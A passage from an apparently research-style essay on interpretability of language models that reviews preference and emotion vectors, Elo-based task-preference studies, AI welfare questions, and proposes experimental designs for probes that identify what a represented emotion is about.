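Other results from the same study make the vector's normal role less certain. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token, Gemma still made the same choice on 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, which is odd because a random direction should carry little information about the tasks. They suggest that the model's choices depend on many directions, so removing this one has little effect. On Qwen, where the probe predicted utilities better than on Gemma, steering had almost no effect, although they tested only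 ten pairs.

A patching experiment offers tentative evidence about what the model stores by itself. The researchers wrote two prompts that offered the model the same two tasks in opposite orders. They then copied the activation at the end of the user's message from one prompt into the other. Across 200 prompts, this reversed the model's choice about 84 per cent of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the choice reversed about 31 per cent of the time. They conclude that this activation stores both the position of the preferred task and which task it is.

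That would be a representation of a particular object, but the explanation doesn't quite fit the design. Reversing the order moves the preferred task to the other position, so "choose the second task" and "choose the poem" should favor different tasks. But the researchers say the two signals agree. Even if the token identifies the poem, it may represent a decision to write the poem rather than how good the poem seemed.

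### Bliss, hostility and 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar experiment with emotion vectors. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from explaining science to planning a terrorist attack, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which it would prefer in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

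They then asked "How would you feel about" each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words that described it. Across activities, the readings for "blissful" and "hostile" correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and −0.74. To test steering, they added an emotion vector at the words for half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. In chess, a player with a 212-point lead is expected to score about 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for evenly matched players. But the activities spanned more than 2,300 points, so a rise of 212 would leave the fraud far below the spreadsheets.

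Across 35 emotion vectors, the ones that correlated most with preference also changed it most when added. A vector's effect depended largely on whether its emotion was pleasant. So these vectors behaved much like Gilg's preference vector, although they came from stories about other people rather than from the model's own choices.

The model's descriptions of the steered activities show how this might work. With "blissful" added at strength 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". It still identified the activity but represented it as good, as an evaluation of a particular thing would. At strength 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. The preference experiment used strength 0.5, so some of the change in Elo may have come from the model no longer representing the options correctly. Gilg's steering was about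 a tenth as strong, so this is less of a concern there.

The readings for individual activities also track the model's preferences less closely than the correlations suggest. The model's favourite activity, openly admitting uncertainty, had an Elo score of 2,885 but a "blissful" reading of only 0.004. Working on something "genuinely boring" scored 1,159 but had a reading of 0.023, one of the higher values on the list. The "blissful" vector may respond to how pleasant an activity is in general, while the model may prefer an activity for other reasons, such as honesty.

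### Preferring a task about something alarming

Anthropic got a different result in the Mythos Preview system card. It gave four Claude models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, had them complete the one they preferred, and compared the resulting Elo scores with emotion readings. Arousal correlated with preference in all four models, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43. The correlations for valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, so the preferred tasks weren't consistently the ones with pleasant emotion readings. In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions that correlated most strongly with preference. The emotions at the other end were mostly flat, such as "indifferent" and "resigned".

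Anthropic concludes that the models represent more engagement on preferred tasks, but not necessarily positive feeling. Peiris takes this as evidence that emotion vectors pick up only part of a richer representation of the situation.

The two experiments differed in their models, their tasks and where in the text the readings were taken. Sofroniew and colleagues took readings on the words for an activity, after asking how the model would feel about it. Anthropic took them on the last token before the reply, where the vectors tend to predict the reply's tone.

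The emotions at those two places could also have different objects. One of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks was a worried owner's request for help interpreting an old dog's abnormal blood test. Someone could be alarmed by the result and glad to help interpret it. An emotion reading just before the reply might reflect alarm about the dog, while the model's choice reflects how good it is to do the task. If so, the weak correlation with valence doesn't count against a representation of the task as good, because an emotion reading that doesn't identify its object can reflect a reaction to something else.

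Researchers could test this by varying the news and the task separately. The dog's blood results could be frightening or reassuring, and the owner could ask the model to explain them or to format them into a table. The dog's prospects should change the emotional tone of both requests, while a representation of how good the task is should depend more on what the model has to do.

Asking a model what it prefers may also give a different answer from observing what it chooses. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, assessed Mythos Preview for the same system card. The model's stated preferences between tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. For example, it tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones.

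### One axis for the good and the true?

The preference vector responds to more than tasks. Gilg and colleagues tested it on 500 true and 500 false statements that both Gemma and Qwen could reliably tell apart. True statements scored higher on average, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar and gave it the statements in the user's message, false statements scored higher instead, by 1.84 standard deviations.

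One explanation is that the vector represents approval of whatever is in the text. An Assistant trained to be honest would approve of true statements, and a character who hates accuracy would approve of false ones. Truth would then be one of the things that can make a sentence good to some characters.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for a more general axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction in which its activations varied most. This direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and predicted the model's answers well. Steering along it changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It also changed the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect",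 but not between "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues compared the judgement axis with other axes by correlating the positions of words or statements along them. The correlation was 0.964 with an axis for pleasant and unpleasant words, and 0.995 with an axis for true and false claims about the alphabet. They therefore call it the Valence-Assent Axis. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

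These correlations don't show that the directions are nearly identical. If two axes both put the true statements at one end and the false ones at the other, the positions will correlate strongly even if the directions are some way apart. In each task, the model is also about to give a verdict, and the researchers took the activation at the last token, where that verdict is ready. The axis might therefore represent an upcoming "yes" more than the goodness of anything. Lu and colleagues found that in smaller models the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct ones, which would fit either reading.

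Their study also differed in the scope of steering, because they added the axis to the whole text rather than to the tokens for one object. The model then preferred whichever word was already positive, which is why "apple" and "banana" were unaffected. In Gilg's experiment, the vector was added at one task's tokens, and the model preferred that task even if it was the worse one. So a similar kind of direction may act like a general inclination when it is present throughout the text, and like an evaluation of one thing when it is present only at that thing's tokens.

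A direction that looks like good and bad doesn't necessarily represent how good or bad a particular thing is. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used conversations in which Qwen3-8B's role was to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash. The researchers subtracted the average activation before the words that satisfied the rule from the average after them. The resulting direction seems to represent being on the right track. Steering upwards along it made the model less likely to go back and correct itself on maths problems, and steering downwards made it more likely.

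Jiang and colleagues then trained models to pick a particular word from a list. In the model's own answer, the preferred word had the highest reading among the options in 21 per cent of trials before training and 36 per cent afterwards. The words in the user's list showed no such increase, and steering an option's tokens there didn't make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the direction reflects confidence in what the model is doing rather than how desirable a word is.

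Adding a positive direction at an object's tokens therefore makes a model more likely to choose the object only if later processing uses that direction in making the choice, as it seems to in Gemma. The results are hard to compare because the studies used different models, and Gilg's own steering had little effect on a Qwen model. Nobody has yet extracted all these directions from one model and steered the same options with each.

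Some evidence suggests that Gemma has one direction that is more general than the rest. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Each new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the original, but did far worse on topics left out of its training. The other directions probably encoded facts such as "this is maths", while the first carried most of what good tasks on different topics have in common.

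### Evaluations and AI welfare

Arguments about AI welfare concern whether things can go well or badly for an AI system in a way that matters morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) discusses consciousness and robust agency as two features that might make a system matter morally. Robust agency roughly means setting and pursuing goals based on one's own beliefs and desires, and it might be enough even without consciousness. The paper describes the argument from agency as more controversial, and doesn't claim that either feature is certain to be enough.

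On some theories, an experience can't feel good or bad unless it involves an evaluative representation. Many philosophers also think of a desire as an evaluative representation that drives behaviour. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who co-authored both this report and the preference study, has made this link for AI systems. If models had no evaluative representations, that would be a reason to doubt that they have desires or pleasant experiences. Finding one removes that reason for doubt, at least for Gemma, but doesn't settle whether Gemma is conscious. Gilg and colleagues say that their experiments don't test consciousness or welfare.

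Choosing something is also different from enjoying it. People book dentist's appointments, for example, without expecting to enjoy them. Williams discusses a study by Ren and colleagues that tried to measure enjoyment more directly. They showed models pairs of past conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The answers were fairly consistent, and a linear probe could predict them almost as well as a statistical model fitted to the answers. But Williams's worry about mistaking a preference for a pleasant state applies to both these answers and the preference vector.

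In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) suggest stricter tests for such claims. They use "functional welfare" for welfare-like states that influence a model's behaviour, whatever the model's moral status. Before attributing such a state, they would check whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If fine-tuning has shifted the state, the model should also still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation. In the evidence on preferences, the measures have agreed poorly so far. Mythos Preview's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices, and pleasant emotion readings didn't reliably accompany the tasks that Claude models preferred.

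It is also unclear whose welfare the evaluations would concern. Gilg and colleagues think that being a welfare subject requires broadly consistent preferences, which makes a persona a better candidate than the model that produces it. In Gemma, the Assistant avoids harmful tasks and an evil persona seeks them out, yet the same vector steers both. But personas don't share everything. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just telling it to act like one, the Assistant's probe was almost no help in predicting the sadist's preferences (the correlation was −0.10).

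## How could a probe take account of what an emotion is about?

Gilg and colleagues showed the model one task at a time, so they knew what each preference score was about. But in the example of Mara's breakfast, both letters are on the table, so a high anger reading from a probe doesn't show which one she is angry about.

An object-conditioned probe would take a named object, such as "the bill", as one of its inputs and output the emotion directed at it. Nobody seems to have published one for emotions. Researchers have built similar probes for simpler facts, such as which person lives in which country, and have tried parts of the five designs below on other questions. All five are still proposals for testing what a model's emotion representations are about.

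### Crossing emotions with objects

One design avoids the averaging across objects that produces emotion vectors. A researcher chooses, for example, 20 emotions and 20 objects, has a model write several stories for each of the 400 pairings, and averages the activations separately for each pairing. The researcher can then split each average into the four parts described earlier and measure the interaction between emotion and object, which averaging across objects would cancel.

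Suppose we look at a single number in the activation, and stories about Mara give these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | About the bill | About the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 9 | 5 |
| Relieved | 3 | 3 |

If the effects of emotion and object added up, we could predict the average for the stories about anger at the scan from the other three averages. Changing the object from the bill to the scan makes no difference in the relief stories, so it would make none in the anger stories either, and we would predict 9 + 3 − 3 = 9. The actual average is 5, and the difference of 4 comes from the interaction between emotion and object.

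The state view predicts a gap close to zero in the readings of an emotion feature, as does the view that the feature encodes only a formal object, such as a wrong or a vanished threat. The appraisal view predicts a gap regular enough that a probe trained on some pairings also works on others. The researcher should check for the gap both along the emotion vectors and in the rest of the activation. If it appeared only in the rest, the model would represent which emotion goes with which object, but not in its emotion features.

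A probe needs to be tested on pairings held out of its training. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models represent who did what to whom, using sentences in which a doctor might treat a nurse or a nurse might treat a doctor. At the last token, a linear probe identified a person's role about 98 per cent of the time when its training had included the same pair of people. When they trained it on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy fell to 28 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute the below-chance score to the setup of the test. At the word for the person, the same kind of test gave 59 to 64 per cent. Either way, the near-perfect score is weak evidence that the probe had learned anything general about roles.

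The main weakness of this design is that an interaction between emotion and object may not represent an evaluation. Fury about a clear scan needs an unusual plot, so the model might represent the oddity of the story instead of what Mara is angry about. Models may also combine features for no obvious reason. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses evidence that they represent whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present, a combination called XOR. One explanation it considers is that a model computes many such combinations early on in case they are useful in later layers. The interaction in a table with two emotions and two objects is an XOR, because it separates anger at the bill and relief at the scan from the other two pairings.

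Pairs of properties unrelated to emotion would provide a control. For example, the bill and the scan result could each arrive in a white or brown envelope. If envelope color interacts with the type of letter as strongly as emotion does, the interaction with emotion isn't evidence of anything special about emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues used twelve stories for each pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, so a first attempt might not need new ones. A researcher could estimate the interaction between emotion and topic from six of a pairing's stories and check whether the other six give a similar result. A real interaction would recur in both halves, while accidental plot details would mostly differ. However, a topic is only a rough stand-in for an object, since a story about an eviction notice may describe someone angry at a neighbour. Researchers outside Anthropic could generate better-controlled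 stories and run the test on the open models in which *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found emotion vectors.

### Swapping the objects of two emotions

A single emotion about a single object doesn't require binding, because a model could represent "anger" and "bill" side by side without recording that they belong together. The second design therefore gives one person two emotions about two objects and then swaps the objects. It can use exactly the same words both times:

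- **Original:** Mara was furious about the bill and relieved about the scan. Later, she put the bill and the scan in a drawer.
- **Swapped:** Mara was furious about the scan and relieved about the bill. Later, she put the bill and the scan in a drawer.

Any method that ignores word order must treat these as the same text. One such method, averaging fixed word vectors, did surprisingly well at identifying emotions in Barenholtz's stories.

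The researcher measures the "angry" vector in the second sentence, where both emotions and both objects have already appeared. Here are some invented readings:

| | At the second "bill" | At the second "scan" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 |
| Swapped | 4 | 5 |

The reading at "bill" is 3 higher than at "scan" in the original and 1 lower in the swapped version. The difference, 3 − (−1) = 4, is the effect of the pairing. "Bill" has a slightly higher average reading than "scan" (5 against 4), perhaps because people are often angry about bills, but this applies to both versions, so the subtraction removes it. Both rows add up to 9, so a researcher who averaged over the tokens would see no effect.

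On the state view, the readings might be 5 and 4 in both versions, so the effect would be zero. A feature that encoded only a formal object would also give an effect of zero. On the appraisal view, anger should follow its object, and the "relieved" vector should show the reverse pattern.

Word order is a confound, because "bill" comes straight after "furious about" in the original sentence. Dawlah and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by putting each person first in half the sentences and second in the other half, regardless of role. They also used several grammatical constructions, including passives and relative clauses. One version of the Mara sentence could read "Mara was furious and relieved about the bill and the scan, respectively", which puts both emotions before both objects.

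This design's weakness is that a positive result might show only that the model tracks grammar. The sentence explicitly links "furious" to "bill", and a model could record that link as it would record that the bill was in the red folder and the scan in the blue one. A version with folders would be a useful control. If "red" and "blue" returned at later mentions of the bill and the scan as reliably as anger and relief, the model would probably be using a general method for binding properties to things. It could still use that method to represent what an emotion is about, but the emotion feature would not need to contain an evaluation.

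Stories that imply the emotions rather than name them would be a stronger test. For example, the company might charge Mara for a flat she has left, so that the model has to infer why the bill would make her angry. But swapping the objects of the emotions would mean changing the events and much of the vocabulary. A good study would probably need these stories for realistic appraisals, as well as texts that name the emotions for tight control.

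The closest existing test on emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios about two people, has no separate objects to swap.

### A probe with two inputs

The third design replaces the linear probe with a bilinear one, which takes a second list of numbers representing the object:

score = aᵀWq + b

Here a is the activation and q represents the object, for instance the model's activation for "the bill" in a neutral sentence. W is a grid with one weight for each pairing of a number in a with a number in q, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies the two numbers in each pair by each other and by their weight, then adds up the products and b. Each emotion has its own W.

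In an invented example, let the activation a be (2, 1), and let W have the rows (3, −1) and (0, 2). Multiplying a by W gives (2 × 3 + 1 × 0, 2 × −1 + 1 × 2) = (6, 0). If the bill is (1, 0), the scan is (0, 1), and b is zero, the same activation gives an anger score of 6 for the bill and 0 for the scan.

The probe has to multiply its inputs. If it only added a score for the activation to a score for the object, the difference between the bill's total and the scan's total would be the same in every story. Such a probe could learn that bills tend to make people angry, but it could not detect that Mara is angrier about the scan.

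A bilinear probe has many more weights than a linear one, which is a disadvantage. With activations of 5,120 numbers, a linear probe for one emotion has 5,120 weights, while a bilinear one has 5,120 × 5,120, or about 26 million. Separate grids for all 171 emotions would need about 4.5 billion. A researcher can reduce the number of weights by requiring W = UVᵀ, where U and V each have 5,120 rows and 50 columns. The probe then compresses each input to 50 numbers before comparing them, and needs 2 × 5,120 × 50 = 512,000 weights per emotion.

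A bilinear probe with access to the whole activation might succeed even if the state view is true, because the model must store what Mara is angry about somewhere. A second probe is needed to test the emotion feature itself, and it should receive only the part of the activation that lies in the space of the emotion vectors. On the state view, this probe should give the bill and the scan the same anger score in both the original and swapped stories, apart from any general difference between the two words. On the appraisal view, its scores should change with the swap, even for objects it wasn't trained on.

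A simpler method, which needs no new weights, is to read the existing "angry" vector where the text later mentions the object, as in the previous design. If that works as well as the bilinear probe, the extra weights are unnecessary. The bilinear probe would be more useful at tokens that belong to no particular object, such as the colon before the Assistant's reply.

### How existing probes link people to facts

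Several studies have already built parts of such a probe. One experiment in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used texts about beakers whose contents change. The probe received a statement about one beaker and judged that beaker's final state from the tokens that had first described it. This was possible because the experiment used BART and T5, whose encoders let earlier tokens use information from later ones. In most current chatbots, though, tokens can use information only from earlier ones. If a story introduces the bill before revealing that Mara is furious about it, the model's representation of the first "bill" can't include her anger, so the probe has to read a later mention.

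*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents the most developed method. Its probes are meant to recover which person has which job from the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Simple probes first identify the names and jobs at individual tokens. For each job, the method then calculates a bilinear binding score with every name and chooses the name with the highest score. Using 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough to calculate this score.

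To find those dimensions, Feng and colleagues removed the information that bound people to countries, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for small changes to the activations of a name and a country that, made together, restored the right answer. The method therefore relies on what affects the model's answers, not only on which patterns distinguish correct pairs from incorrect ones.

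Each test text contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six in 97 per cent of texts written from simple templates, but in only 55 per cent of short stories. Most of the lists of facts they produced for the stories were nearly right, and their average overlap with the true list was 0.90 out of 1. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" came before the template texts, the model's own answers were completely correct for 7 per cent of texts, while the probes recovered all six facts in 98 per cent. So this kind of probe can show which facts a model has represented even when its answers are wrong.

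To adapt the method to Mara, a researcher could identify the token "furious" as an emotion and find which object it is most strongly bound to. This wouldn't work for a story that only implies her fury, because it has no such token. The binding scores also became unreliable when the text mentioned a third person, which could be a problem here because a sentence about Mara and her two letters already contains one person and two objects.

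A fixed set of dimensions might also fail on new stories. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that the part of the activation that contains binding information shifts between contexts. The shift follows a consistent pattern, so a probe might be able to correct for it.

### Changing what the anger is about

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in the way we expect. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that in arithmetic, linear probes could detect whether a digit had to be carried, but steering along the probes' directions did not correctly change the model's carrying.

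The fourth design therefore changes only the information about the object and observes what happens. Feng and colleagues provide a suitable operation. Let P pick out the part of an activation that lies in the 50 binding dimensions. The researcher replaces that part of the activation at "bill" with the corresponding part from "scan", and vice versa:

a_bill ← a_bill − Pa_bill + Pa_scan

Everything else about the two words should stay the same. When Feng and colleagues did this with two people's names, the model changed its answers about which country each person lived in. Random sets of dimensions did not produce this effect without also changing which names the model saw.

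After such a swap, a researcher could let the model continue the story. Without the swap, the model should have Mara ring the electricity company to complain. If the swap has changed what her anger is about, the model should have her ring the clinic instead.

That result alone would be compatible with both views, since the information could be outside the emotion feature. To tell them apart, the researcher would patch only the part of the activation in the space of the emotion vectors from the swapped story into the original. The patch should go at a token that belongs to neither letter, such as the full stop, because anger placed at the word "scan" could attach to the scan even if it had no object of its own. The state view predicts that Mara will still ring the electricity company, while the appraisal view predicts that she will ring the clinic.

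This design needs a control for patches that only make the model talk about one of the objects. Dawlah and colleagues added directions meant to represent a given person as the one who acts. In Gemma-3-12B, this made the model more likely to name that person, while a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. But it did no more than a direction for someone absent from the sentence to change how well the model distinguished sentences where the person acted from sentences where someone acted on them. Their edits may have been too weak, though, since a separate test of their editing method failed in all three models. In Mara's case, a patch could similarly make the model mention the clinic more often, whatever she is angry about.

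The closest experiments on evaluation added a preference or emotion vector at the tokens for an option. Gilg and colleagues found that when both tasks were harmless, subtracting enough of the preference vector from one of them completely controlled the choice, but adding it had only a small effect, perhaps because the model already rated most of those tasks highly. Researchers should therefore test changes in both directions. However, these experiments added an evaluation chosen by the researcher and didn't alter the object of an emotion that the model had already represented.

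### Does the emotion spread to other things?

The last design tests whether an emotion stays directed at its object. A model first reads something upsetting, such as a letter from a landlord who is unfairly keeping a deposit. It then judges unrelated things, such as a kettle or a vague message saying "Your results are ready". In half the runs, an added sentence names the source of any emotion, for example by warning that the letter tends to upset readers.

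If the letter induces a general emotional state in the model, its judgements of the kettle should become more negative. Naming the source of the emotion might reduce this effect, as it did in Schwarz and Clore's experiment when sad students blamed the room for their mood. If the model only represents an evaluation of the landlord, its judgements of the kettle should stay the same whether or not the source is named.

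Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, ran something close to the first half of this. They had each model imagine a scene that would evoke an emotion such as anger, without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the conversation while the model played a card game with four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run, while the other two pay $50 and make money overall. On average, the induced emotions did not significantly change how the models played. In some settings, anger made them less sensitive to losses or led them to settle early on a few decks.

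The lack of an average effect could count against a mood that spreads to everything, or it could mean that the scene produced no lasting state. Ho and colleagues checked whether the scenes had induced emotions by asking models to rate the emotion expressed, which a model could do just by recognising what the scene was about. They compared emotional scenes with a neutral condition and didn't test whether naming the source of the emotion made a difference.

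Williams points out that none of the three main studies of pleasant and unpleasant states in language models tested for biases of this kind. In animal experiments, researchers teach animals that one cue predicts a reward and another a punishment, then show them a cue in between. Animals in a bad state more often treat the ambiguous cue as a sign of punishment. Researchers could run a similar test on a model using an ambiguous message. Williams also cites a finding that fearful people make pessimistic judgements while angry people make optimistic ones, so a study that grouped all negative emotions together might miss these opposite effects.

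This design's weakness is that the text may influence the answers without producing anything like an emotion. A model may keep writing in the tone of the letter, or treat the warning as an instruction to disregard the letter. It may also have read about the human experiments and give answers that match their results. A warning of similar length about something irrelevant would help with the second problem. Using steering to induce the emotion, as Berg and Kaiser did, would help with the first, because the text could be identical in every condition.

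The design also addresses the objection that the other four would miss moods. If Mara is irritable about nothing in particular, a probe that must select an object might select the bill as the best match available. Feng and colleagues' method has this problem because it always binds a job to whichever name scores highest. Their simpler probes, which look for names and jobs, can return "none" when every score is below a threshold. An emotion probe needs the same option for objects, and it needs to be tested on stories about people who are irritable or cheerful for no reason. A result of "none" could still mean that the probe missed the object, so testing whether the emotion spreads would provide separate evidence of a mood.

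### Could the probe do the binding itself?

Suppose the activation at the end of Mara's story encodes that the bill came before the scan and, separately, that anger came before relief. The model may never combine these facts, but a sufficiently powerful probe could combine them to predict that Mara is angry about the bill.

This is a serious problem for a quadratic probe, which multiplies numbers within the same activation. It is less of a problem for the bilinear probe, because once we choose an object, q is fixed and the score is only a weighted sum of the numbers in a. The probe then can't multiply the two facts about order. It could still use order if the bill always came first in its training stories, so the researcher has to vary where the bill appears. Taking q from a neutral sentence is also safer, because a q taken from the story may contain the object's position, which the probe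 could match with the emotion's position. Feng and colleagues took both activations from the same text and found that their 50 dimensions partly reflect word order.

Another useful check is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and sees how well it learns them. The labels here could be a random "yes" or "no" for each pairing of an emotion and an object. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 93 on the random ones may just be memorising, but memorisation is a much poorer explanation if the second score is 55. This check matters most when the test uses pairings from the training stories, because a probe can't learn to predict random labels for new pairings.

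Researchers also need to know whether the result is specific to the model they are probing. They can train the same probe on the output of a text encoder given the same stories, as Gilg and colleagues did for preferences. If both probes do equally well, the original may only have found information that any good representation of the text would contain. The encoder may also represent that Mara is angry about the bill, so equal performance wouldn't show that the model lacks this information, but it would leave little reason to call the information the model's own evaluation.

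Feng and colleagues' comparison with another method shows why one successful test isn't enough. They used training to find 50 dimensions whose exchange would make the model swap two people's countries. These dimensions worked for the two people, but the full method recovered all six facts in none of the template texts when it used them for binding. It recovered all six in 97 per cent of the texts when it used the researchers' own dimensions, which they had also found using texts about two people.

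### Too many pairs, and too many places to look

A practical objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Crossing 171 emotions with 1,000 objects gives 171,000 pairings. Twelve stories for each pairing would make more than two million stories, ten times as many as Sofroniew and colleagues used.

A probe doesn't need to be trained on every pairing of emotion and object if it learns something systematic about them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Separate linear probes could read the state of the board, and the researchers found that they could build these probes from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. If a model represented emotions and objects in a similar way, a few hundred pairings might be enough to predict the rest.

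But Othello has only 64 squares, and nobody can list everything a person might be angry about. Some objects, such as the fact that a contract is missing, don't correspond to a single word. A probe could represent such an object with the activation at the end of a short sentence, though researchers would have to check that this works. Holding out whole kinds of object, such as everything medical, would be a stricter test than holding out pairings of familiar ones. If the probe failed that test, the objection would be right, and researchers could make claims only about the objects they had tried.

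Information about an object may also be spread over several tokens. A story can refer to the bill as "the letter", "it" and "that ridiculous demand". A null result at one of these doesn't show that the model has lost track of the object. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active directions associated with vocabulary words. At the token for the person, this cut the model's accuracy about who had acted from 99 to 74 per cent. At the last token of the sentence, it made no difference. A researcher who tried only the last token would have missed the effect. (The other two models showed no damage specific to binding in either place.)

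Combining the readings from every mention of an object, and patching those mentions together, would help. Feng and colleagues found that different expressions for the same person share binding information, which suggests that "it" and "the bill" could count as one object. But patching more tokens also changes more of the story. If Mara then behaves differently, it is harder to say that only the object of her anger has changed.

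### Testing on text that people wrote

A probe that works on invented stories may fail on ordinary writing. It could be tested on data from research on sentiment towards particular targets, which labels attitudes to individual things within a sentence. In "The food was wonderful but the waiter was rude", the food gets a positive label and the waiter a negative one. An object-conditioned probe for valence should recover both labels from the same activation, which a probe that gives a single sentiment score could not do.

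The headlines in *GoodNewsEveryone* label an emotion's target separately from its cause, so they would allow a test for specific emotions that Mara's two letters don't. For anger at the friend who ate the emergency chocolate, a good probe should score the friend higher than the chocolate. If it scored them equally, it might be responding to anything connected with the anger.

In natural text, emotions and their objects go together in predictable ways, so a probe could do well just by associating politicians with anger and storms with fear. Natural text therefore isn't suitable on its own. Researchers would need to find headlines with unusual combinations, or compare the probe with one given only the names of the objects.

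### Asking for the object in words

Some tools translate activations into text, so they might name the object without special training. Dawlah and colleagues tested one called the J-lens, which links each word in a model's vocabulary to a direction and lists the words most active in an activation. Such a list might contain "anger", "bill", "relief" and "scan" for both versions of Mara's story, and it wouldn't show which emotion went with which letter.

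Their results suggest that this is a real limitation. A linear probe identified roles only 57 to 59 per cent of the time from the part of the activation that the J-lens uses, and did slightly better with a random part of the same size. A quadratic probe didn't help, although it can detect some forms of binding that a linear probe can't. Most of the information about roles was in the part that the J-lens discards. The researchers didn't test emotions, but a monitor that relied on such a list could easily confuse a model's anger at a user with a user's anger at the model.

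Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. A researcher could apply this method to activations from the end of both Mara stories and check whether the descriptions name the right letter each time.

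The describing model's output might reflect only what is likely, since an angry person with an electricity bill is probably angry about the bill, so the swapped story is more informative. With the reconstructing model, a researcher could also change "furious about the bill" to "furious about the scan" in a description, turn the edited description back into an activation, and patch that into the original story. If Mara then rang the clinic, the description would have captured something the model uses. Reconstruction is imperfect, so the right comparison is with an activation rebuilt from the unedited description. Dawlah and colleagues suggest trying these autoencoders on their own sentences about roles, which would be a sensible step before trying emotions.

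### When does a reading count as a representation?

Zare assesses emotion vectors against four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for representations of belief. Readings should be correct (accuracy), they should be consistent with each other and survive rephrasing (coherence), the same method of reading should work across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use the representation appropriately in what it does (use). Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the others. A probe trained only for accuracy, for instance, may detect something that merely accompanies the truth in its training data.

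Zare thinks emotion vectors do best on the criterion of use, because steering with them changes behaviour. But this evidence doesn't show the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotions. Nobody has systematically tested whether the readings stay the same when the text is rephrased. It is also unclear what consistency would require, since one emotion doesn't logically imply another.

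Some of these conditions are easier to test when the probe takes account of the object. It should give the same result for "Mara was furious about the bill" and "The bill infuriated Mara", but a different result if the bill and the scan are swapped. To meet the uniformity condition, a probe trained on household letters should also work on quarrels and illnesses. The patching experiments would test the use condition more precisely than steering does, because the predicted change is in behaviour towards one thing and not another.

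The largest difference concerns accuracy, which Zare argues has no direct counterpart for emotions because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true or false. A probe can still be right or wrong about whose emotion it is and what it is about. If a story makes it plain that Mara is angry about the bill, a probe that outputs "the scan" is wrong. Whether her anger is appropriate is a separate question, which depends on whether she owed the money.
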